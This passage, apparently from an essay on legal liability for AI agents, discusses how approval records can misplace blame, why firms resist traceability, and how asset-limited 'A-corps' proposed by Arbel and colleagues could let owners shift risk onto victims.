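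A record of approvals can also lead people to blame the wrong person. A clerk who must approve 200 of an agent's payments a day has little control over any one of them, but the clerk's signature is on them all. The company needs to record who set the number of approvals and who chose the agent's permissions, because those people could have prevented a bad payment more easily than the clerk.

Firms also have reasons not to keep such records. Arbel and colleagues observe that everyone who makes or uses agents risks liability and would therefore prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. They conclude that too few firms will adopt A-corps voluntarily and that the law will have to require them. The EU changes the incentive more modestly, by presuming that a product is defective when its manufacturer withholds evidence.

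The objection has more force against A-corps than against ordinary attribution. An agent without property cannot absorb a claim, so a victim has to look for a person or firm behind it. An A-corp can absorb one, up to the amount it owns. Suppose it has assets A and a probability p of causing a loss L. If its owner is not liable, the most it can expect to pay is

p × min(A, L).

An A-corp with $500 in assets and a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss has an expected payout of $5, while the expected harm to others is $1,000. An owner could set up many such A-corps and let each take risks that the owner would never take personally. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, as they do for some risky businesses. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but a victim would then have to prove that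 the owner was careless, much as the invoice company's client must now.
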